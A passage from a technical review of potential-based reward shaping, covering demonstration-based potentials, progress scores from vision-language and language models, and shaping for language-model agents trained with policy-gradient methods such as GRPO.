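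All four maze agents also finished with better scores than the demonstrator, whose average was −327.5. The unshaped agent did so too, so the demonstrations can't be the reason. The demonstrations affected how quickly the agents learned, while the task reward defined what counted as improvement.

Using more observations from each of the ten Mario demonstrations (100, 500 and then 953) significantly raised the dynamic form's total reward but did not significantly change its final score. In three small control tasks, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared the similarity potential with one based on a reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning. The similarity potential sped up learning by using local information, but the recovered reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations. This fits how they are built, since one bad demonstration directly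 changes the similarity potential around every state it visits but only shifts the weights of the recovered reward.

### Density models for robot arms

Searching for the nearest demonstrated state works poorly when states have many dimensions. Wu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to judge how typical a state-action pair is of the demonstrations, and they tried two kinds. The first, a normalising flow, transforms a simple bell curve step by step into the distribution of the data, which makes it possible to compute the density p(s,a) of any pair. The potential is

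Φ(s,a) = c log(p(s,a) + ε)

where c is a scale and ε is a small constant that stops the logarithm from going to minus infinity. The second kind, a generative adversarial network (GAN), trains a generator to produce fake pairs and a discriminator D to give higher scores to real ones. The potential is then cD(s,a). Both potentials are fixed before reinforcement learning begins.

The method uses TD3, which trains a critic and an actor, a second network that outputs the action. The actor learns to choose the action that maximizes the critic's shaped value plus the potential. Adding the potential is the correction that potential-based advice needs. If the critic's values start near zero, the sum starts near the potential, which gives a neural network the head start that a table gets from its initial values.

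The correction is only as accurate as the critic. Suppose a demonstrator took a poor action, which has a potential of 5 while similar actions have 0. A perfect critic would learn a dip of 5 at that action. If the critic is too smooth and learns a dip of only 3, the action keeps a false advantage of 2. The actor improves its choice by small adjustments, so it may get stuck there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a sharply peaked potential can trap the agent in this way. They penalise steep slopes when training the flow, but the designer has to tune the strength of the penalty.

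Far from the data, the flow's potential levels off at c log ε, which gives the agent no direction and produces a small misleading reward. With c = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.99, the floor is −13.8, and each move between two pairs on the floor earns 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14. The theorem guarantees that this reward cancels in the long run, but a critic that starts near zero may at first assign value to wandering far from the data. Adding a constant to the potential to raise the floor to zero would remove the misleading reward. The GAN's potential has no such floor. Its training limits how steeply the score can change between real and generated pairs, but not elsewhere, so its scores in distant states could be almost anything.

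Terminal potentials were not an issue in these experiments because episodes always ran for their full length and the published algorithm bootstraps after every move, including the last. A task with true endings would need the usual zero potential in its terminal states.

### How imperfect demonstrations affected the robots

The first tests used a simulated arm that had to insert a peg into a hole or move an object to a target. The arm received a reward of -1 at each step until it succeeded. The demonstrations were close to optimal, and each method had five runs with different random seeds. TD3 without shaping never found the goal, and pure imitation succeeded only from some starting positions. Both kinds of shaping learned the tasks, although the GAN version failed with one of the five seeds.

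To test imperfect demonstrations, Wu and colleagues simplified peg insertion to two dimensions and a fixed start. Some demonstrations lifted the peg much too high. Others pushed it away from the best path at points the path has to cross, so imitating them conflicted directly with the task reward. Both shaped agents still found the best policy. The performance of TD3 with an imitation penalty depended heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.0001 on the task objective, it settled on a worse policy. With 0.01 it did much better, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it reached the optimum. GAIL, a well-known imitation method, failed even with good demonstrations, so its failure here can't be attributed to the bad ones.

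On a real arm, the researchers used only a near-optimal trajectory, and the reward included a halfway level for holding the peg above the hole. The agent with GAN shaping found a good policy after about 200 episodes, while the unshaped agent did not discover the goal. Performance then fell because, according to Wu and colleagues, the agent was straightening its path to save time, which made the peg hit the holder more often. The evidence that this method tolerates poor demonstrations therefore comes from one simplified simulation, while the real-arm experiment shows that it can speed up learning from good ones.

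### Learning progress from videos

Recent methods often learn from videos, which are easier to collect than records of a robot's states and actions. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a network that learns to judge how far a task has advanced from unlabelled expert videos, without a language model. In training, it receives three frames, numbered i, j and g, and predicts the ratio

|j − i| / |g − i|

The potential of the current image is the predicted progress from the episode's first image towards a goal image. For frame 30 of a 120-frame video, counted from the start, the correct prediction is 0.25. The potential doesn't depend on the action, so the agent doesn't need to add it back when choosing actions.

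*ProgAgent* claims that the shaped rewards preserve optimality, but this depends on how two details are handled. The potential should be close to 1 at the goal, so a program has to replace it with zero if the episode ends there. The potential also depends on the episode's first image, so the same state can have different potentials in episodes that start in different places. A learner with one value per state then needs the starting image as an extra input.

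Small steps forward can also earn a penalty here because of discounting. If the task takes 300 steps and the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1, each correct step raises it by 1/300. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for a correct step is positive only while the potential is below 0.33, so every correct step in the last two thirds of the task gets a small penalty.

A network trained only on expert videos may give high scores to images unlike any it has seen. *ProgAgent* counters this by also training the network on the agent's own experience, pushing its predictions on that experience towards zero progress and high uncertainty. This makes the potential dynamic, so without matched pairing the agent could gain reward for visiting the unfamiliar states whose potential the training lowers.

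*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns the temporal distance between two frames from videos without action labels. It describes its approach as closely related to potential-based shaping, with a reward of V(o_t) − γV(o_(t+1)), where V measures how much of the task remains at image o. This is the standard shaping formula with Φ = −V. The potential is zero at the goal, where none of the task remains, but not where an episode ends in failure.

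A distance estimated separately for each pair of frames is safe to use as a shaping reward only if it behaves like a difference of potentials, which means that, without discounting, the estimates around any loop add up to zero. If a network scored a step forward as 0.10 and the same step back as −0.08, an agent could earn 0.02 each time it went back and forth, just as the bicycle agent earned reward by riding in circles. Measuring each image's progress from a fixed start avoids this, because the reward is then the difference between two images' scores.

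In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a potential from only five demonstrations, but a language model writes the structure of the program that computes it. They note that an arm that drops an object at the last moment can get almost the same shaped return as one that never picked it up. A very similar problem led Cipollone and colleagues to keep nonzero terminal potentials.

### When the demonstrator knew more than the agent

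Recorded data can mislead even if the demonstrator acted perfectly. For example, a driver who hears ice warnings on the radio might take the short road only on dry days. The records would then contain only quick, safe trips on that road. An agent without a radio would drive there on icy days too, so a value estimated from the records would be too high for it. Statisticians call this confounding, because a hidden cause affects both the driver's choice and the result.

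*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) uses an upper bound on each state's optimal value as the potential, rather than an estimate of that value. The bound is calculated before the agent starts learning, using a known maximum reward and a version of the Bellman equation that allows for hidden causes. Because the potential depends only on the state, the agent doesn't have to correct its choices. The paper combines this potential with Q-UCB, a form of Q-learning that favours actions it has tried less often. It proves a better bound on regret, the reward lost while learning, than for Q-UCB alone. No other method in this section has a comparable result about learning speed. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the approach to continuous control by training a neural network to approximate the upper bound on value.

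The upper bound and *ProgAgent*'s potential have opposite effects far from the data. A valid upper bound has to stay high wherever the data don't rule out a high reward, which gives the agent a reason to explore there. *ProgAgent* lowers the potential of unfamiliar states, which draws the agent back towards the expert's route. The upper bound is better if the demonstrators missed the best route, and it fits Wiewiora's warning that initial values below the true ones can make exploration extremely slow. *ProgAgent*'s potential may be preferable on a physical robot, where exploring an unfamiliar state can break something.

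## Can a language or vision-language model's progress score serve as a potential for an agent?

Pretrained language models, and vision-language models that also take images, can often judge how far a task has progressed without a demonstration. How safe it is to train an agent on that judgement depends on how the reward uses it.

Some systems let the model write or replace the reward. Eureka, as Bahrpeyma describes it, has a language model write reward code, trains agents on it, and has the model revise the code based on the results. This selects rewards that work in tests, but no theorem guarantees that they preserve the original task's optimal policy. Other systems keep the task reward and add the model's progress score to it at every step. A program can also use the score as a potential Φ and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the task reward. The 1999 theorem can apply only to this last use.

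Suppose a robot arm is waiting beside a button it should press, a model gives that position a score of 0.9, and γ is 0.99. If the score is added as a bonus at every step, the arm can collect a discounted total of 0.9/0.01 = 90 by waiting there forever. Using the score as a potential instead gives each step of waiting a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009.

Early potentials from language models required states to be described in text. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a 2025 method by Fuxiang Zhang and colleagues that encodes a language model's background knowledge in a potential, but relies on a hand-written translation of states and actions into text. Bahrpeyma's review also covers a 2024 method by Bhambri and colleagues that turns language-model plans into shaping rewards, and classes it as having no guarantee. A vision-language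 model does not need the hand-written translation because it can take an image of the state as input.

### Learning a potential from pairs of images

VLM-PBRS, the method that Müller and Kudenko propose, needs only a camera and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." It works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, while the program stores the camera images.
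2. The program draws 20 random pairs of stored images. For each pair, it asks a vision-language model what the images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which one is closer to achieving it. The model can also answer that there is no difference.
3. A neural network trains on the answers collected so far and learns to give each image a score r.
4. The program turns the scores into potentials, recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored moves, and lets the agent continue. Every 4,000 steps it asks for 20 more answers and retrains the network.

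The network learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choices. The probability that image i wins against image j is

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)]

If the network scores two images 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the model will choose the first. The loss for each choice is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the chosen image. The loss is 0.31 if the model chose the first image and 1.31 if it chose the second, so training moves the scores towards agreement with the model's choices.

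The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9σ(r(s)), or 0 if s is terminal

where σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal's reward of 1, in line with Müller and Kudenko's earlier work on scale.

This potential flattens as the model's accuracy falls towards 50%, and below 50% the better image gets the lower score. If the model ranks a given pair of images correctly with probability a, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by log[a/(1 − a)], which is 1.10 for an accuracy of 75%, 0.41 for 60% and zero for 50%.

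The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 3 to every score fits the model's answers equally well but changes the potentials. Scores of −1 and 1 give potentials of 0.24 and 0.66, while scores of 2 and 4 give 0.79 and 0.88. The shaping reward for moving from the worse state to the better one falls from 0.41 to 0.08. Retraining could therefore change the size of the shaping rewards even with no new information about the task.

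### The same answers as a reward and as a potential

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven tasks for simulated robot arms. Four came from Meta-World, where the arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where other kitchen objects clutter the view. They compared VLM-PBRS with the task reward alone, with a reward that people wrote using privileged information, and with RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that learns a reward from a vision-language model's preferences. For a fair comparison, they added the task reward to RL-VLM-F's learned reward. They trained each method five times per task, using the soft actor-critic algorithm.

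To measure the accuracy of the answers separately, they took 100 images per task from expert runs and queried every pair in both orders.

| Task | Correct answers | Answers used as a potential | Answers used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than the human-written reward | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster than the task reward alone | Similar improvement |
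| Open a drawer; open a door | 47.7%; 48.5% | Slightly better than the task reward alone | Did worse than with a potential |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than the task reward alone | Similar improvement |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster than the task reward alone | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster than the task reward alone | Interfered with learning |

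The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative, because both methods used the same prompts and the same kind of network but differed in how the score entered the reward. In these tasks the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the object spends in its goal position, and episodes have a fixed length of 500 or 280 steps. A raw score is also added at every step, so its errors build up alongside the task reward.

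Suppose the network gives a score of 0.9 to an arm hovering beside the button and only 0.2 to an arm that has pressed it. If the raw score is added to the reward, the agent receives 0.9 per step for hovering and 1.2 per step after pressing the button. The error cuts the advantage of pressing from 1 per step to 0.3, so an agent might take a slower route through states with high scores. With VLM-PBRS, the potentials are 0.81 and 0.18. The agent still receives about 0.37 for the step that presses the button and almost 1 for every later step, but about −0.008 per step for hovering.

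The comparison with the task reward alone is less reliable because the agents' replay buffers differed in size. The agents with learned scores had buffers of 200,000 moves, while the agents with the task reward or the human-written reward had buffers of a million. Some of the difference in learning speed could come from buffer size.

### How accurate the answers have to be

The accuracy figures don't predict which tasks the agent learns fastest. Accuracy was 59% on the button task, where the agent did better than with the human-written reward, and up to 75% on the kitchen tasks, which the agent learned more slowly and less reliably. The kitchen tasks are harder to explore, and the experiments on them used a different model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters instead of Ovis2 with 16 billion. Unlike the Meta-World prompt, the kitchen prompt also included an instruction to compare the state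 of the target object first and the gripper's distance second, which is the rule the researchers used to decide which answers were correct.

Ovis2 also chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, regardless of which image it was. VLM-PBRS limits the harm by showing the images in random order, so this bias helps each image as often as it hurts it. The useful information comes from the comparisons in which the model chose the first image. In the window task, it did so only 6% of the time, but the published counts imply that more than four out of five of those choices were right. In the drawer task, at most about two out of five were right, so those choices were misleading.

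A cleaner test replaced the model with a program that started from the correct answers and flipped a fixed share of them at random. In 20 runs per setting on the door task, agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, with a clear benefit at 60% accuracy and above. Agents given mostly wrong answers tended to do worse early in training than agents given only the task reward, but they later overtook them, even when every answer was wrong.

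A potential that always points the wrong way can't have helped by guiding the agent. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it made exploration more efficient, which would fit Devlin and Kudenko's finding that random potentials can improve results by changing how agents explore. The smaller replay buffer may also have contributed. Beating the task reward alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers contain useful knowledge. A better comparison is with an agent trained on answers that are right half the time, since it has the same buffer and the same changing rewards but gets no information from the answers.

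The amount of feedback mattered less than its accuracy. Results were worst with five answers per batch, but were similar with 10, 20 and 40. A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels made no difference.

### The dispute over retraining

Müller and Kudenko base their claim of policy invariance on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem. Bahrpeyma's review does not confirm the claim, because the published description leaves unclear how the program rescores old moves. Updating only the potential of the state each move leads to would lose the guarantee, while also updating the potential of the state before the move would make the 1999 theorem apply instead of the 2012 one.

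After each retraining, Algorithm 1 recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer with the updated network. The paper defines a shaping reward as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so the pseudocode, taken literally, updates both potentials. The claim of policy invariance is therefore right if the program follows the pseudocode and handles episode endings correctly, but it relies on the 1999 theorem, applied again after each retraining.

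Two details could still cause errors. First, while the agent is acting, the program computes only the potential of the state it arrives in, which suggests that it reuses the stored potential of the previous state. The first move after a retraining would then mix an old potential with a new one, though this affects at most one move in 4,000 and the next recomputation corrects it. Second, the network scores images, but the replay buffer in the pseudocode contains only state vectors. A working program needs the images from before and after every stored move, and one that kept only the later image could easily make the mistake that Bahrpeyma describes.

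Bahrpeyma's objection is harder to answer for learning, because neither theorem shows that an agent with a neural network will find an optimal policy while its rewards change about 250 times in a million steps. The changes probably get smaller, because each one comes from training on all the answers so far, and the last batch of 20 joins about 5,000 others. Müller and Kudenko don't measure this, and they list agents that can cope with changing shaping rewards as future work.

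### Progress written as code

A program avoids retraining altogether if a language model writes the potential once, as code. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, give GPT-4o a description of the robot, its surroundings and the task. In a single response, the model writes a list of subtasks, a function that works out the current subtask from the state, and a function that measures progress. With subtasks numbered from zero, the potential is

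Φ(s) = number of the current subtask + fraction of it completed

An arm that is halfway through its third subtask has a potential of 2.5. The agent's reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) plus a bonus when the task succeeds. The agent also receives the current subtask's description, such as "grasp object", encoded as numbers.

Because the function determines the subtask from the current state, a mistake lowers the potential. An arm that drops its object returns to an earlier subtask and loses the progress it had made, so repeatedly crossing the boundary between two subtasks earns nothing extra. This works for objects on a table, whose positions show what the robot has already done. It would fail in a task where the state looks the same before and after a subtask, such as one that requires passing through the same hall twice.

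Theorem 4.1 in the paper restates the 1999 result for this reward, with the same proof. Zhang and colleagues also repeat Wiewiora's proof that a fixed potential has the same effect as a set of starting values, and conclude that their potential speeds up learning. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers Q-learning with a table and they train neural networks. It also applies equally to bad potentials, which amount to bad starting values.

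The evidence for faster learning comes from experiments on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five runs each. The method outperformed the alternatives on nearly all the tasks. The alternatives included Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the whole reward function, and ELLM, which gives the agent goals suggested by a language model. On two of the hardest tasks, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the alternatives succeeded less than 15% of the time, while the new method nearly always succeeded.

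Zhang and colleagues also trained some agents with the progress score itself as the reward. These agents' success rate rose and then fell, while the reward they collected kept rising, because they were learning to collect progress without finishing the task. Learning was stable when the same score was used as a potential, which is direct evidence that the form of the reward matters.

### A faulty progress function

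Generated code can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues print one example, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. One of its variables has no definition in the prompt. If it means the object's starting position, and the goal is 20 centimetres from there, the function gives these values:

| Situation | Intended progress | Value from the printed code |
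|---|---|---|
| Gripper approaching the object | Rising from 0 to 1 | 0 throughout |
| Gripper 20 cm above the object | Between 1 and 2 | 1.4 |
| Gripper 5 cm above the object | Between 1 and 2, and higher than before | 1.1 |
| Object lifted by 1 cm | Just above 2 | −17 |
| Object 10 cm from its start and 10 cm from the goal | 2.5 | 2 |
| Object 12 cm from its start and 8 cm from the goal | 2.6 | 2.3 |
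| Object at the goal | 4 | 1 |

The code for the approach divides the gripper's current distance from the object by the gripper's distance from the object's starting position. These distances are equal until the object moves, so progress stays at zero. For the grasp, the code measures the gripper's height, so progress falls as the gripper comes down to grasp the object. For the final stage, the code divides the distance to the goal by the distance the object has travelled, and the distance travelled is tiny just after the lift.

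With γ = 0.99, an agent that lifts the object by 1 centimetre gets a shaping reward of about −18. It recovers this as it carries the object further, because the function is fixed and the potentials cancel. But an agent that has only just learned to grasp will first experience a large penalty for lifting. The high success rates make it unlikely that the agents were trained on exactly this function.

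The last row may help explain what went wrong when agents received progress directly. If a function like this one is the reward, an agent earns 2.3 per step for holding the object just short of the goal and 1 for finishing, apart from any success bonus.

Even a perfect progress function of this kind has the same problem with discounting as a potential that counts the steps of a plan. For the agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, γ was only 0.8. At a progress of 2, the shaping reward would be positive only if an agent completed more than half a subtask in one step. The agents still learned, which suggests that PPO can handle the negative rewards. Dividing the progress by the number of subtasks would shrink these rewards but not change their sign.

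### Measuring progress against milestones

If a model rates progress from 0 to 1, it is unclear what a score of 0.63 would mean. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead ask which milestones the agent has reached. Their agents are language models that act through text in two simulated worlds, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for primary-school science experiments.

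For each task, a pretrained model reads the task description and one successful expert run, then writes an ordered list of milestones with a value for each. For washing a cup, the list might give 0.10 for seeing the cup, 0.25 for picking it up, 0.40 for carrying it to the sink and 1 for completing the task. While the agent trains, the same model, with its weights fixed, reads what the agent has done and seen and picks the milestone that best matches the agent's progress. That milestone's value is the potential.

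Zhao and colleagues first tested whether pretrained models can make such judgements without further training. Seven models compared pairs of situations from the same task and were right 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. They chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, against 15% to 20% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B, which later supplied the potentials, chose the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

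The pairwise figure may overstate how well the score would work for shaping, which depends on the difference between one step and the next. In ALFWorld, the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal progress because their correct order was uncertain, and successive steps are often such pairs. Milestones reduce this problem because the potential changes only when the agent reaches a new one.

The researchers then trained three language models with GRPO, which lets an agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. They compared a version of GRPO that scored only the final outcome with one that used potentials to score each action separately.

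| Agent | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

Success rates rose in all six comparisons, by 5.1 percentage points on average over three runs each. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the potentials. The second version also gave each action its own discounted return, while the first gave every action in an attempt the same credit, and no experiment tested the two changes separately. The milestones also contained information from a successful run of each task, which the outcome-only agents never received.

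### A potential without the theorem

The system in *World Potential Model* doesn't preserve the optimal policies, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They compute the shaping reward with γ = 0.99 but discount the resulting rewards by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, per step. Cheng and colleagues use the same combination to shorten an agent's horizon. Because the two discount factors differ, the potentials don't fully cancel when the discounted rewards are added up, and attempts that make progress early and keep it score higher than attempts that reach the same result late.

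The leftover terms can also reward going in circles. Suppose an agent that can see the cup picks it up and puts it back, and the evaluator raises the score and then lowers it again. The agent gains 0.148 for the first move and loses 0.151 for the second. Discounting the loss by 0.94 leaves it about 0.005 ahead. With matching discount factors it would lose 0.002, the same as if it had waited.

Success is worth 10, which keeps this incentive small. Attempts last at most 30 actions, and success on the thirtieth is still worth 1.7 at the start of the attempt, whereas differences in potential can add up to at most about 0.86. A failed attempt therefore can't outscore a successful one from the same start. But when every attempt in a group fails, which is common early in training, GRPO rescales whatever differences remain, so a small reward for a pointless loop can have as much influence as a real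 success would. The potentials can also help most in these groups, since an agent trained only on outcomes would learn nothing from them.

### Endings and lost causes

None of the three systems fully tests the rule that terminal potentials must be zero. VLM-PBRS includes the rule in its definition, but its episodes end only when time runs out. Its pseudocode stores transitions without a termination flag, which suggests that the critic always bootstraps, so the ordinary potential should be used at the time limit. If the code sets the last potential to zero instead, the target for that transition is too low by up to 0.89. This would affect one transition in 500 in Meta-World and one in 280 in the kitchen. A task that ended when the robot reached the goal or broke something would test the rule properly.

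Theorem 4.1 in *Progress Reward Model* doesn't mention terminal states, though its proof requires their potentials to be zero. The printed potential function gives 1 for success and would give 2.3 to an arm that ran out of time with the object 8 centimetres from the goal. If the learner treated both as terminal states, the failed attempt would be left with 1.3 more potential than the successful one, and the success bonus would have to offset that difference.

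*World Potential Model* gives a successful attempt a final potential of 1 and lets a failed one keep its last score. This deliberately gives credit for a near miss, much as Cipollone and colleagues did in their grid of rooms. But the score measures what the agent has already accomplished, even if it can no longer finish the task. An agent that has completed four of five steps and then destroyed the last ingredient may keep a score of 0.8, whereas the optimal value function, which is the ideal potential, would drop to zero. A program could ask the model whether the task is still possible, but answering requires predicting what will happen next. According to Müller and Kudenko's summary of a 2025 comparison by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, language models do this unreliably in environments they haven't trained on.

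### Different scores for the same state

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because programs usually sample its output at random. This matters only if the variation affects the shaping reward. In VLM-PBRS it has no direct effect, because the network combines conflicting answers into one score per image, which stays fixed until the next retraining. Generated code also returns the same number every time. But if a system queries a model to score each new situation, the variation can affect the reward directly.

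Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an episode has 30 moves and no discounting. If the program requests a score once on arrival at each state and stores it, the errors at intermediate states cancel when the shaping rewards are added up. With a terminal potential of zero, only the error in the starting score remains. If the program requests a new score on each departure as well, every state between the start and the end contributes two separate errors, and the standard deviation of the total grows to about 0.77. The average shaping reward is still that of a fixed potential, so the best policy doesn't change, but the agent has to learn with almost eight times as much noise in the total shaping reward.

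Errors that depend on how the model is prompted are more dangerous, because they don't average out. A program might show a model the images before and after each move and ask how much progress the move made. A model that favours the second image, as Ovis2 did, would report progress for almost every move, so an agent could collect reward by moving back and forth. Scoring each image separately prevents this.

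When a score depends on the past, two routes to the same state can receive different scores, and a learner with one value per state then credits the wrong action. In the cup example, the milestone for picking up the cup reads "The agent has successfully picked up the target cup." If the agent puts the cup down again, an evaluator could reasonably count the milestone as met, because the agent did pick up the cup, or as unmet, because the agent no longer holds it. GRPO avoids the learner's error because it uses the returns of whole attempts and has no critic. *Progress Reward Model* has a milder version of the problem. Its printed function uses the object's starting position, which varies between episodes and isn't among the agent's listed observations. Adding the starting position to the observations would fix this.

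### Why a wrong score can stall an agent that uses it correctly

According to Bahrpeyma's review, Gupta and colleagues (2023) identified settings where potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance. A small calculation shows how this can happen with a model's score. Suppose a model mistakes a cupboard handle for the drawer handle, so it assigns a potential of 0.8 to touching the cupboard and 0.2 to the surrounding states. The agent has never reached the goal, all its values start at zero, and γ is 0.99.

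Staying at the cupboard gives a shaping reward of −0.008 per step, and leaving gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.8, or about −0.60. Over an endless future without reaching the goal, both choices are worth exactly −0.8, as the theorem requires. But the agent has to learn this, and after it has tried each action once, staying looks far better. With a learning rate of 1, it takes 139 updates before the estimated value of staying falls below that of leaving. When the agent finally leaves, it gets a shaping reward of 0.59 for moving back to the cupboard, so it is likely to return before it finds the drawer.

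The agent can escape through random exploration, and its first success begins to correct its values. If the drawer is many moves away, the agent may not reach it before training ends. VLM-PBRS also draws images at random from those the agent has already seen. When the agent is stuck at the cupboard, most of those images show the cupboard, so the model has little chance to compare it with an open drawer.

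Reducing the scale of the potential doesn't free the agent sooner. Until the agent reaches the goal, all its rewards come from shaping, so dividing every potential by ten divides all the agent's value estimates by ten and leaves their order unchanged. It still needs 139 updates to get free. A smaller scale helps only after the agent first reaches the goal, because the reward for reaching it can then more easily outweigh the shaping rewards from the wrong scores.

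## What does a potential do when the agent being trained is itself a language model?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and search for information. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, so shaping could help. Several papers from 2026 cite the 1999 theorem to argue that their extra rewards are safe. Whether they are right depends mostly on what happens to the score of the finished answer and on how the training algorithm divides credit among the parts of an answer.

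### Every prefix is a state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. The state includes the whole prefix because the best continuation depends on all of the text, not just the latest token.

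The state is the text so far, so any fixed program that scores unfinished text is an ordinary potential over states. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the problem of two routes to one state can't arise. However, the number of states is enormous. In one of Chan and colleagues' experiments, the model chose among 50,257 tokens at each of up to 512 positions, so the same long prefix almost never occurred twice.

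Answers come to an end, so developers usually set γ = 1. If R is the reward for the finished answer, the shaped return is

R + Φ(end) − Φ(prompt)

As in any task with endings, Φ(end) has to be zero.

### When tools and users write part of the text

A search agent writes a query, and a search engine adds the results to the text. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) includes these retrieved passages in the state, along with the agent's own words. The agent no longer fully controls the transition, but the theorem also holds for random transitions, so a potential over the text remains valid.

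The text may also record only what the agent has observed rather than the full state of the world. In the tasks in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), for example, the agent succeeds if a database ends up in the right condition, but the conversation may not show everything in the database. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that a potential over such histories of observations is still safe under the usual conditions.

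*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tool results provide context but are excluded from the training objective, so the model isn't trained to write them. The training program must still count the shaping rewards that fall on tool results. Suppose the potential is 0.2 until the search results arrive, then rises to 0.7, and is zero at the end. The shaping rewards add up to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, the same total an agent that never searched would get. If the program drops the 0.5 because it falls on text the agent didn't write, the total becomes −0.7, and the program penalizes useful searches.

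### Shaping as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods make each token more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. For one answer, the update is

Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) G_t

Here π(a_t|s_t) is the model's probability for token a_t after prefix s_t, and ∇log π is the change to the model's weights that makes the token more likely. G_t is the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, shaping turns G_t into G_t − Φ(s_t).

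The extra term depends only on the prefix, so it is the same whichever token the model writes next. Averaged over the possible tokens, it contributes

−Φ(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The potential is a baseline, as Canonaco and colleagues proved for policy-gradient methods in general. It changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

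Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and a single number controls the choice. Token A leads to a reward of 1 and B to a reward of 0. The slope of log π with respect to that number is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Potential of the prefix | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

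A potential equal to the expected reward removes all the noise in this example. A potential of 10 makes the noise far larger, so the model would need many more samples to learn the same thing.

This also limits what shaping can do when the model never succeeds. If every possible answer gets a reward of 0, the average update is zero with or without a potential, so an exact potential adds only noise.

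### Three answers to the same question

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and usually gives each answer one total reward. It subtracts the group's average from that total and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

Shaping has no effect at all in this arrangement. Take three answers to a prompt with a potential of 0.4:

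| Answer | Task reward | Potential halfway | Shaping rewards | Shaped total | Advantage, unshaped | Advantage, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Second | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 − 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Every total falls by 0.4, so subtracting the average removes the shaping exactly. If all the answers fail, their totals are still equal, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

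The potential matters again if each token gets its own reward-to-go. For the second halves of the three answers, the shaped values are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.9. The third answer gets the lowest value because it was going well halfway through and then went wrong, whereas the second already had little chance of success. The potential acts as a baseline here, so these differences average out over many samples, but in a small group they can make the update less noisy.

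Normalising each step separately is riskier. The MT-GRPO algorithm, as the paper on tool-calling agents describes it, divides each turn's reward by the group's standard deviation for that turn before adding up the turns. Suppose the changes in potential average zero in both turns, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An answer whose potential rises by 0.2 and then falls by 0.2 gets 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, although its potential ends where it started.

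With a learned critic, shaping has an effect only while the critic is inaccurate. Once the critic has learned the shaped values exactly, it predicts V(s) − Φ(s), and subtracting this from the shaped return G_t − Φ(s_t) gives the same advantage as without shaping. Until then, a good potential supplies part of the value estimate that the critic has not yet learned.

### When the judge's last score stays in

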